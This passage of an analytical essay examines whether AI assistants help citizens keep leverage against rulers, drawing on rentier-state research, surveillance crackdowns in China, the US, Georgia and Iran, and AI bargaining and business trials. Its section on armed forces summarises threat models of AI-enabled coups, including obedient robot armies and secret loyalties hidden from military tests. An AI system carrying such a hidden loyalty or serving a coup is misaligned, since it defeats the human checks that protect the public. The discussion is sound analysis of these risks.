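With assistants, the threshold is h = 0.625, since 30 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 15. Below h = 0.5, the ruler would refuse even if the strike were certain to succeed. Assistants multiply the leverage people already have, so they double the ruler's expected loss in both rows, but a loss that was small without them remains small.

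That benefit is large while people do most of the work. At h = 0.9, the ruler agrees only if people have the assistants. Without them, the ruler would refuse even if people produced everything. Help with thinking can sway a ruler because better planning should make a strike more likely to succeed.

People's share of output is only a rough measure of how much they could stop. If a tenth of the population ran the power stations on which the machines depended, a strike by those workers could cost the ruler far more than a tenth of his income. Growth can also shrink people's share without making their strikes less costly to him. Suppose automation raised output to 450 while people went on producing 90. Their share would fall to 0.2, but a successful strike would still cost the ruler 27, and with assistants he would still concede something that cost him 15. He would refuse a concession that cost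 67.5, the same fraction of the larger output. People could keep enough leverage to defend what they had while losing any claim on the new wealth.

The example also assumes that the ruler does nothing new. He might use AI himself to find the organisers, which could bring the chance of success back down to 0.4 or lower.

### Oil states as a test

No country yet lives on income from AI, so both groups of writers turn to rentier states, which live largely on income from a natural resource. If rulers tend to ignore people whose taxes they do not need, oil-rich autocracies should be slow to become democratic.

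In a review of the research, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2015) finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has made a successful transition to democracy. Ross cites a statistical synthesis of 29 studies, which also found that oil had a harmful and robust effect on democracy. Minerals other than petroleum show no consistent link with autocracy.

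Ross also describes an experiment on why taxes might matter, involving 1,863 villagers in the Indonesian district of Blora. Villagers in the taxation group monitored their officials more closely, while those in the windfall group did not. This suggests that independence from taxes changes citizens as well as rulers. An AI assistant could make a district's accounts much easier to go through, but it would not give people a taxpayer's motive to check them.

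Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion about oil in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), where they found no resource curse. They argue that countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways that earlier studies failed to measure, so they followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they counted 45 as either unharmed or better off politically.

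Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with the earlier findings for most of the period. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies took most of the profits in oil-producing countries outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. From about 1980, non-producers became democratic at more than twice the rate of producers, and at five times the rate of countries with at least $500 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross also point out that many oil states grew somewhat freer only because most of the world did, and that they lagged well behind countries without oil.

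Ross is a party to this dispute, but his review cites a later study by Joseph Wright and colleagues that also found an effect between 1980 and 2007 and none between 1947 and 1979. The timing makes the rentier theory more convincing, because oil began to protect autocrats when they began to receive the profits. It also complicates the comparison with AI, because a government gains independence from its people only if it can collect the profits. If foreign companies earned the profits from AI, a country might lose its workers' taxes and get little in return, just as many oil-producing countries got little before nationalisation.

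Rulers with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout that period. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's sultan to spend on his people. Drago and Laine, who quote them in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that the threat of revolt would help under advanced AI, because a ruler could detect most threats early and could take back his concessions once he felt safe. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the same problem with rulers' promises.

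Norway is the best counterexample. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and its wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each inhabitant. Yet it is one of the freest and richest countries in the world. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to its finance ministry, points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. Few countries can develop all of these quickly.

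Norway nevertheless gives only limited reassurance about AI, because its government still depends on its people. About 70 per cent of state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff the ministries and the army. Oil money can replace taxes, but a state still needs people to patrol streets and process permits. If AI could do that work too, it would remove kinds of dependence on people that no oil state has escaped. Drago and Laine add that oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them.

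### Can rights outlast the need for people?

The right to vote can outlast the threat of revolt that won it, which is why the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model prefer it to money. Their account therefore gives no reason to expect people to lose the vote as soon as they lose the power that won it. Courts, too, may go on applying a law long after the people who forced parliament to pass it have died.

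The model, however, assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that elites have more to lose by excluding people who already have votes and parties. But their *Theory of Political Transitions* mentions many Latin American coups that specifically aimed to reduce redistribution, so some elites have thought exclusion worth the risk. Elites have less to lose if the people they exclude can no longer strike or withhold taxes, so Kulveit and colleagues expect civil liberties to become easier to remove.

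Evidence from oil-rich democracies supports the reply more than evidence from oil-rich autocracies does. Ross reports that studies disagree about whether oil weakens democracies. Some find that it makes them more stable, and others find no such benefit. A smaller group finds that it may strengthen rich democracies with good institutions but help to destroy poorer or weaker ones. Strong institutions seem able to survive when a government gets much of its income without its citizens' work, but nobody knows whether they could survive if it got nearly all of its income that way.

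Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions are slow to change, but think that material incentives shape societies in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical, whatever their foraging ancestors had been like. That change was slow, and a right that lasted even two generations after people were no longer needed would give them time to gain something more secure, such as part ownership of the machines. But the right would be worth little unless officials and police were still willing to enforce it against the government.

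## Automated surveillance, policing and armed force

Part of the third premise of the resource objection is that those who hold armed force can use AI to reduce the number of people they need. Enforcement has six steps: the authorities have to identify a person, locate them, decide to act, reach them, coerce them and detain them. Machines can do much more of the work in some steps than in others. The table gives an assessment of each step as of 2026, based mainly on immigration raids in the United States and crackdowns on protest in Georgia and Iran.

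| Step | What machines do | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Match faces from phones, street cameras and stored footage with official records | Checking the match, if anyone does |
| Locate | Map addresses, look up number plates, flag faces on a watchlist | Watching buildings, following cars |
| Decide | Produce leads and matches that officers and judges often accept | Choosing targets, charging, sentencing |
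| Reach | Freeze a bank account from a distance | Stopping vehicles, going to homes and workplaces |
| Coerce | Put financial pressure on people through frozen accounts | Threatening, restraining, beating, shooting |
| Detain | Very little | Arresting, transporting, guarding |

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence on whether such tools work is older and comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. In 28,023 of the contracts, public-security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. They wanted to know whether unrest led local police to buy the technology, and whether having it reduced later unrest.

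When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest they could attribute to the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest happens, but it has no obvious effect on the local police budget. This method gave a larger effect of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

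The effect on later protest was harder to measure because police buy the software where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places could make facial recognition look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in places with more and less of the technology. An extra standard deviation of facial recognition weakened the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together weakened it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and public banks had bought.

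Although the weather was close to random, purchases of facial recognition were not, so a police force that bought it may also have become harsher in ways that don't appear in the contracts. The result for hospitals and schools makes that explanation less likely, as does a check that accounted for police hiring. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error about half its size. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

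The study found that police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. Desk officers don't face crowds, so the shift to desk work could make refusals to follow orders rarer even in a force that stayed the same size, though the study did not test that.

### Immigration raids in the United States

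In American immigration raids, much work remains after a machine has identified someone. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photo of a person's face with government records and returns a name and sometimes an immigration status. Agents have used it more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, says the app is lawful, and officials say it has sped up arrests and reduced detentions of people who have legal status. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have also used it on American protesters.

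ICE also has an app for locating people, called Elite, which officers described in an Oregon court case. It maps people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean only that they had once dealt with the immigration authorities, so the map could include naturalised citizens. Its leads were generally not accurate, according to testimony reported in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. Officers used ordinary police methods for the rest of the operation. They watched blocks of flats before dawn, read number plates to a colleague who looked up the owners, and followed a van without confirming who was driving. They took the people they arrested to Tacoma, in another state.

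The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a $30 million award to the software company Palantir in April 2025 for a surveillance platform called ImmigrationOS. It also lists a facial-recognition app for state and local police from November 2025. Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity to choose which drivers to search, as Tim Cushing reported at Techdirt in September 2026, though local police still have to pull the drivers over.

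Minnesota gives a rough idea of the labour involved. Early in 2026 the federal government sent thousands of agents there, and they relied on Mobile Fortify throughout. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an article opposing the technology, cites a City of Minneapolis estimate that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, that is at most two arrests per agent on average. A face scan takes seconds, but it saves little of the time that agents spend driving, waiting and guarding people. ICE has not become cheaper either, since Congress has allocated it an additional $75 billion.

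### Fines in Georgia and night arrests in Iran

Georgia's government found a way to punish protesters without detaining them. Mass protests followed its decision in November 2024 to suspend the country's bid to join the European Union. Police beat demonstrators and used water cannon and rubber bullets, but the protests continued. People then began to receive fines of 5,000 lari, about twice the average monthly income, for blocking the road. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced* traces the identification of these protesters to Polyface, facial-recognition software that the interior ministry has bought from a Moscow company since 2013.

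Polyface can scan a crowd without an operator. It picks out a face in a live camera feed, keeps it on screen for a few seconds until it has a usable image, and moves on to the next. Staff can also steer a camera towards someone who interests them, or load a list of activists whose faces will trigger an alert. An earlier contract allowed only 30 operators at once. The ministry had that limit removed in 2024, which suggests that it wanted more people watching as well as more automation.

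A demonstrator may learn of a fine only weeks or months later, when the unpaid debt has triggered an automatic freeze on his bank account. The government can therefore coerce him without sending police to his door. OC Media reports that the number of cameras grew when police left the streets.

Judges still made the decisions, at least formally, but a judge who approves whatever the police produce restrains them no more than an automated system would. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025) reports that courts fined Gota Chanturia, a teacher, 365,000 lari for blocking the road 73 times. Defence lawyers said that officers who claimed to recognise protesters in surveillance footage were never questioned in court.

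AlgorithmWatch concludes that surveillance broke the protest movement after physical force had failed. Several former protesters told its investigators that they stopped protesting because of the cameras and fines. But parliament had also raised the fine tenfold and later made repeat offences a crime, and the government had seized the funds activists used to pay one another's fines. How much the software contributed to the decline in protests is therefore unknown.

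Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people were still gathering outside parliament every evening in June 2026. The government also needed jailers for anyone who would not give in. *Tbilisi Protesters Persist Amid Arrests and Fines* includes an interview with Saba Khomeriki, a computer engineer who had 85,000 lari in penalties and whose bank accounts were frozen. He refused to pay and kept protesting, and in October 2025 he was sentenced to eight days in jail.

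Human security forces crushed protests in Iran that peaked on 8 and 9 January 2026. The government put the number of dead at 3,117, while an activist news agency had counted more than 7,000, according to *Iranian security use dragnet spanning the entire country to arrest protesters*, an Associated Press report in The Standard. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) cites early estimates of more than 30,000. Enough members of the security forces obeyed orders for the government to survive without needing robots. The possibility that security forces would refuse orders saved demonstrators in Serbia in 2000, but it is an unreliable protection even when every soldier is human.

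Cameras became more important after the shooting. Activists who monitor the arrests say the authorities used footage from streets, shops and drones to trace demonstrators to their homes and workplaces. Human Rights Watch (2026) puts the reported arrests in the tens of thousands. Abdelilah and Métézeau obtained Iranian contracts for the purchase of FindFace, another Russian facial-recognition product. One licence, for about €80,000, covered identifying 100 million faces in stored images and video. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, says the authorities can identify people from recordings and arrest them once the situation calms. He assumes they used FindFace in January, but nobody has been able to verify this on the ground.

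The delay weakens one of a large crowd's main protections, which is that the police cannot arrest everyone at once. With recordings, a much smaller force can arrest the participants one household at a time. But each arrest still requires people to carry it out. The agents who came for the sisters Nyusha and Mona Nakhii at two in the morning arrived in half a dozen cars.

### Whether an assistant helps the person being policed

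A good personal AI assistant could not have stopped a camera from taking the picture of anyone in these cases. EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, says that ICE does not let people opt out of a scan and keeps the data for 15 years, even on citizens. A lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago alleges that an agent pointed a phone at a 16-year-old on a bicycle who had told the agents he was a citizen, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. Even if an assistant had explained the law to him, he would have had no way to decline a scan.

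An AI assistant could advise protesters on how to avoid identification and which streets have cameras, but Georgians worked this out themselves. OC Media's *Georgian Dream is watching* describes demonstrators in surgical and carnival masks. Parliament responded by penalising masks, and in October 2025 it made repeated mask-wearing punishable by up to two years in prison. Many people then stayed at home to avoid the cameras, which was presumably the government's aim.

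An AI assistant could help someone misidentified by facial recognition find the right document and explain the error, but this makes no difference if the officer is free to disregard the evidence. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that the app, Mobile Fortify, returned two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials told him that an apparent match is "definitive" and that an officer may ignore even a birth certificate, according to Common Dreams.

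She may do better later, if a court is willing to overrule the police. In the Oregon case, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction on 27 February 2026, after finding that the plaintiffs would probably show that ICE had unlawfully arrested people without warrants. Such cases take many hours of collecting statements and comparing officers' testimony, and AI can shorten that work. In Tbilisi, an AI assistant could have drafted 73 appeals for Chanturia in an afternoon, but his lawyer says the courts confirmed the ministry's fines without considering whether they were proportionate.

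People can document abuse without waiting for a sympathetic judge, though doing so may put them at risk. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine showing that ICE's data on people can reach the officers who screen travellers. Someone who films a raid may therefore be questioned about it at the border. In Iran, one group verified the names of more than 2,200 detainees through relatives' reports and local contacts, despite an internet blackout. AI could speed up such work for people abroad, but the blackout would cut off people inside the country from any assistant that runs on remote computers. The agents who arrested the Nakhii sisters also made them hand over their phone passwords, which would have exposed any saved conversations with an AI assistant.

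When agents arrive to arrest someone, an AI assistant with a network connection can alert a lawyer or a relative, but it cannot keep the agents out or release the person from a cell.

### Errors, suppliers and records

Errors in automated enforcement restrain a government only if it has to answer for them. Elite's poor leads worked against ICE in Oregon, where the judge drew attention to them. But if a government wants to frighten people off the streets, fining the wrong person may work almost as well as fining the right one, because everyone else learns that going near a protest is risky. Elene, a researcher in Tbilisi, no longer attends the protests and takes a longer route to work to avoid the cameras around parliament.

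Surveillance systems also need software suppliers and hardware repairs. In one video from Iran, a hooded man climbs a pole and smashes a surveillance camera while a crowd cheers. Depending on a supplier exposes a ruler to pressure, but seldom from his own citizens. If Polyface failed, Georgia's government would need help from a company in Moscow and could go on ignoring the demonstrators. Even the company may have little leverage over the government now, since Georgia obtained a perpetual licence in October 2024. Iran's contracts also had no time limit.

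The case against automated enforcement is strongest where it draws on records. Leaked company documents revealed Iran's purchases of FindFace, and investigators worked out what Polyface could do partly from public tenders. In Oregon, officers had to testify about their app and their group messages. An AI assistant can search thousands of pages of such material for a journalist or a defence lawyer. However, the same technology lets Georgian officials reconstruct when a person came to each protest and how long she stayed, so good records can help either side, depending on which can get a court or the press to act on them.

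### Armed forces that would need almost no people

These tools still depend on people who are willing to use force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers what would happen if more advanced AI removed that need. A general who wants to seize power today has to persuade soldiers to join him, which he can seldom do in an established democracy. If AI systems trained to obey him replaced the soldiers, he would not have to persuade them, and they could not refuse, leak or delay his orders. He could eventually use machines to replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

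Arendt's exception for robot soldiers might come about without anyone planning a coup in advance. In a scenario imagined by Forethought, an army hurriedly buys combat robots during an international crisis. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first. Robots trained to refuse unlawful orders would have to recognise them even in a constitutional crisis, when courts and ministers disagree about the law. Commanders may not trust a machine with that judgment. A developer might also build in a secret loyalty that military tests failed to detect.

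A small force can be enough for a coup, as it was in Dahomey, so a plotter would not need a fully automated army. Suppose, as an invented example, that he needs five battalions and each will independently obey him with probability 0.7. The chance that all five obey is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If machines that always obey replace three of the battalions, the chance rises to 0.7², or 49 per cent. The machines are probably even more dangerous in practice, because real battalions watch one another, and soldiers who know that three battalions are certain to march may join the likely winner.

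All this is still a forecast. Forethought wrote in an April 2025 paper that its scenarios required AI far more capable than any that then existed, and that military AI followed instructions while human operators were responsible for the legality of its actions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they would still need robot bodies to do physical jobs such as guarding a prison. The paper cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though the robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Military leaders also have reason to be careful about automating their troops, because whoever controls the software could take command of the automated forces.

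The paper partly supports the diffusion claim. It argues that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had AI's strongest capabilities in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, because others could keep the group in check. But it predicts that developers will withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons and delay the release of others. Access to the same model as a general would also not give a citizen the general's drones. A parliament or a rival branch of the armed forces could do more with equal access, because it would have legal authority or troops of its own. Forethought therefore recommends sharing advanced capabilities among several independent institutions and barring any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

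## Turning AI assistance into money

An AI assistant might help a citizen earn more money, even if it cannot give her armed force, and money pays for lawyers, fines and time off work. A few thousand dollars might have kept Laura Mack in her flat in Raleigh. An assistant can help someone ask for donations, but most people get money by selling their work or goods, or by negotiating a better deal.

Advice rarely brings in money by itself, because it needs what economists call complements, the other things that make it valuable. A new bakery owner with an excellent plan from an AI assistant still needs an oven, a lease, a food licence and customers who trust her bread. She may have to borrow to buy the oven, and banks lend more readily to people who already own assets. A bakery chain with the same plan already has all of these complements and could act on it right away.

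An advantage that everyone gets also tends to disappear. If only one web designer used AI, she could finish a ten-day job in two days and still charge for ten. Once her rivals had the same AI, they would undercut her until the price covered roughly two days' work. Her customers would gain and she might sell more websites, but she would keep little of the savings on each one. More of the income would go to people with something competitors cannot copy, such as a well-known name or a good location.

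An assistant that acts online also needs permission from the websites it uses. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how websites use terms of service, technical barriers and lawsuits to keep out AI agents, even agents that a customer has authorised to act for her. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's authorisation as well as the user's. Pattison and colleagues think agents could shift power towards customers by comparing prices, challenging unfair charges and making it easier to switch suppliers. But under such a rule, the companies with most to lose from these agents could block them.

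### Bargaining when both sides have AI

An invented example shows when equal access to AI would help the weaker side. A citizen and a firm can make a deal that leaves them better off by a combined 100. They split this surplus in proportion to their bargaining skill, which is 1 for the citizen and 4 for the firm, so the citizen gets 20.

| Effect of AI | Citizen's skill | Firm's skill | Citizen's share of 100 |
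|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Adds 5 to each | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Multiplies each by 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Multiplies the citizen's by 5 and the firm's by 10 | 5 | 40 | about 11 |

AI adds skill if it supplies something the firm had and the citizen lacked, such as knowledge of what similar flats cost. It multiplies skill if people get more out of it the more they already know. Real assistants probably do both. If the same AI multiplied each side's skill by 5 and then added 5, the citizen's skill would rise from 1 to 10 and the firm's from 4 to 25, and she would get about 29. The more AI adds relative to how much it multiplies, the closer equal access brings them to an even split. If the firm has a better model, its larger multiplier can cancel the citizen's gain.

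The amount a citizen gets also depends on the size of the surplus. If AI doubled the surplus to 200, an 11 per cent share would give her about 22, slightly more than the 20 she started with, though she would be weaker relative to the firm.

The example also leaves out what each side would do if the talks failed. A tenant who has to move by Friday has little bargaining power against a landlord with ten other applicants, however well her assistant writes. The assistant might help her more by finding a second flat than by negotiating skilfully over the first.

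### How many agents each side can run

The firm in the last row of the table has a better model than the citizen. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways access to AI agents can differ. Availability is whether a person can get and use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, skill and whether anyone sells it to her. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability and temperament, and its ability to use other systems such as databases. Quantity is how many agents she can run at once.

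Agents differ from most earlier tools because running many of them is more like directing a workforce than owning a better computer. A landlord with 4,000 flats could assign an agent to each tenant and learn from every negotiation which offers tenants accept. The tenants might also have 4,000 agents between them, but each tenant would see only her own negotiation, so they would need to organise and pool what they knew to get the same benefit.

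Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved performance, especially on harder tasks. Several ordinary agents may even beat one advanced agent, which might help someone who can only afford cheap ones. However, the benefit of adding agents can drop steeply when they are very similar, because their work overlaps. A company's thousandth agent may therefore add far less than its first, and a citizen with a few good agents might be less outmatched than one would expect from counting each side's agents.

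People who can pay more still get better AI assistance. Premium subscriptions buy stronger reasoning and faster answers, and running a large group of agents costs even more. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have basic agents, but inequality to persist in the most valuable uses. They also point out that people with fewer alternatives may rely more heavily on their agents, so a bad answer or an interruption in service would hurt them more. But agents that filled in forms and found unclaimed benefits could help poorer people most, since paperwork burdens them most and richer people already had this kind of help.

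### What happened when agents bargained

Anthropic tested the effect of quality with real goods. For *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco each got $100 and told Claude, the company's model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their Claude agents then posted offers and haggled on the office messaging system for a week, and no human could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

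In that market, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market whose deals did not count. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, differences between the employees are unlikely to explain the difference in results.

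Opus, the stronger model, got sellers $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item and saved buyers $2.45. The average price was about $20, so using Opus was worth roughly 12 or 13 per cent to either side. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated the Opus deals at 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Competition improves a product when dissatisfied customers leave, but people who can't tell that their assistant bargains badly have no reason to change it. They also could not make up for a weak model by telling it to be tough, since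 aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' original asking prices.

*Project Deal* is weak evidence about bargaining between citizens and companies. The employees volunteered, had equal budgets and traded with colleagues, and none risked losing a home. Opus may have been better at finding promising deals, which would make its effect on prices look larger than it was. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits if customers believe the expensive one pays for itself.

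*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulation, used sellers that behaved more like companies. Nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and property. Only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Buyers with a weak agent paid about 2 per cent more than they would have with an agent as strong as the seller's, while sellers with a weak agent received about 9.5 per cent less. A shopper may therefore lose less from having a poor agent than someone selling a car or a craft product would.

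These percentages are rough. They come from 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, and the average payment was above $1.4 million, so expensive property must strongly affect them. The models are also old, but their mistakes are still a useful warning because the worst ones affected users with little money. One small Qwen model exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent or less for the stronger models. It did so when budgets were tight and never when the buyer could afford the full retail price.

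Citizens may not be able to protect themselves just by getting the strongest model, because stronger models don't always win negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between suppliers and buyers, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each pair had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand there was for the product.

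More capable models created more combined value for the two sides. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. But the stronger model did not always get the larger share. When Alibaba's most capable Qwen model sold to other companies' models, it kept only 27 per cent of the surplus, the worst result of any top model in that role. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. A person choosing an assistant would therefore need to know how it behaves as a buyer or a seller, which she could not learn from its general test scores.

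Patience had the largest influence on the split. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose by delay, and this accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that their design produced. A user whose rent is due on Friday can't wait as long as a firm with savings, though she can tell her agent to bargain as if she could. In the experiments, each agent knew the other side's stated patience, so the results don't show whether a firm would believe her bluff.

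Large companies already use such agents. Walmart has them negotiate with thousands of suppliers over small contracts that are rarely worth an employee's time. Small suppliers used to have some protection because a giant customer could not afford to haggle with all of them, but cheap agents remove that protection. Agents could also let suppliers and shoppers dispute bills that were once too small to contest, but only if the company is willing to negotiate.

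### Does AI advice help small businesses?

Running a business tests whether people can turn advice into money. Otis and colleagues ran an early trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. A randomly chosen half got an adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the other half got an online training guide. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no significant average effect on revenue or profit.

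The average hid a difference between weaker and stronger businesses. Among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than most, those with the adviser ended up nearly 10 per cent worse off than those without it. Among the stronger half, the adviser may have raised results by more than 15 per cent.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers but differed in how they used them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Struggling owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or buy advertising, which raised their costs or shrank their margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and an internet café owner rented out gaming accessories.

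The trial supports the view that AI multiplies existing ability, and weaker owners did worse with the AI adviser than without it. The results are dated, since four in five of the owners had never used generative AI and models have become much more capable since 2023. Results for subgroups are also less certain than the overall result. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the adviser costs only a few dollars per person and is "just a few tweaks away" from helping nearly everyone. That is plausible, but it would take another trial to test it.

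AI had a more equal effect on a set exercise. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave a business problem to 1,174 adults with widely varying schooling. AI narrowed the gap between the more and the less educated but did not close it, and a gap also appeared when people later worked without AI. Participants were told what problem to solve, whereas a shopkeeper has to decide that for herself, which may be why the Kenyan results were the opposite. David's rent appeal in London was closer to the exercise, because the law had already set the question and a tribunal would check the answer.

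The best evidence that AI can replace some of the resources people lack comes from a later trial of 515 high-growth startups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). All the startups got access to leading models, usage credits and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

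The firms that studied these examples found 44 per cent more uses for AI and were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other firms. They wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment, without wanting more staff. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that used AI to sort tenders, check compliance and price its bids. The startup went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme without hiring technical staff.

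This result seriously challenges the claim that thinking converts weakly into money. Know-how raised revenue and reduced the need for capital, and it is easy to copy. But the largest gains went to the top tenth of firms, and founders of high-growth startups already have skills and contacts that most people don't. The firms in the comparison group had the same AI, so the trial also shows how much money firms can miss out on when they have access to AI but lack the know-how. The trial cannot show how much of the gain would remain if every competitor studied the same examples.

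Evidence about more ordinary people is more limited. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), a small trial comparing 52 students, those who practised with an AI system scored 7.1 percentage points higher on their business plans, though a better plan may not lead to more income. J-PAL's *AI for social good* reports that profits at small and medium-sized Czech firms grew, compared with similar firms, after their workers trained in using AI, but that research is still under way. Two other trials involve poorer business owners. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* is one, and *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026), which tests an AI mentor in Kampala, is the other. They should give a better idea of whether newer assistants help people who start with little.

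### More new firms, mostly small ones

If AI made it much easier to earn a living without an employer, more people should be starting businesses, and they are. Americans filed a record 5.7 million business applications in 2025, according to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The small business boom* (2026). Applications from one-person firms have risen more than 20 per cent since early 2025, according to a Nasdaq analysis in Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026).

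AI is only one possible cause of the boom, which began during the pandemic, when many people lost their jobs or started working from home. The Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks in America's central banking system, lists retail and professional services among the industries where applications have grown most. An online shop may have been started with little help from AI.

Comparisons between industries provide stronger evidence. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) finds that after generative AI spread, industries more exposed to it had 20 per cent more startup formation than less exposed ones. The growth reached regions with little venture capital and few specialised workers, which suggests that AI partly made up for the lack of both. Although the new firms were smaller, employment and wages rose across the industries as a whole. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares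 areas instead. After ChatGPT's release, areas that already had a lot of AI activity gained about eight more small firms per quarter than others, but fewer large firms started there.

Applying to start a business does not guarantee an income, and most applicants are unlikely to become employers soon. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) counted 534,947 applications in September 2026 and projected that 29,022 of them, or about 5 per cent, would lead to businesses with a payroll within a year. The others will not necessarily fail, since many will be businesses with no employees.

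A citizen who works for herself can have some leverage, since no employer can sack her for joining a protest. But she may depend on a marketplace that can remove her listings or a bank that can close her account. An account freeze like those in Georgia could stop a sole trader's business. Savings in a bank help her more against a landlord than against a government that can order the bank to block them.

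Larger companies also use AI more than smaller ones. The Czech National Bank's *AI in European firms* reports that more than half of large firms in the European Union used it in 2025, against fewer than a fifth of small ones, and suggests cost and complexity as reasons. Cost cannot be the whole explanation, because payment records studied by JPMorganChase show that American businesses with employees use AI more than one-person businesses at every level of revenue.

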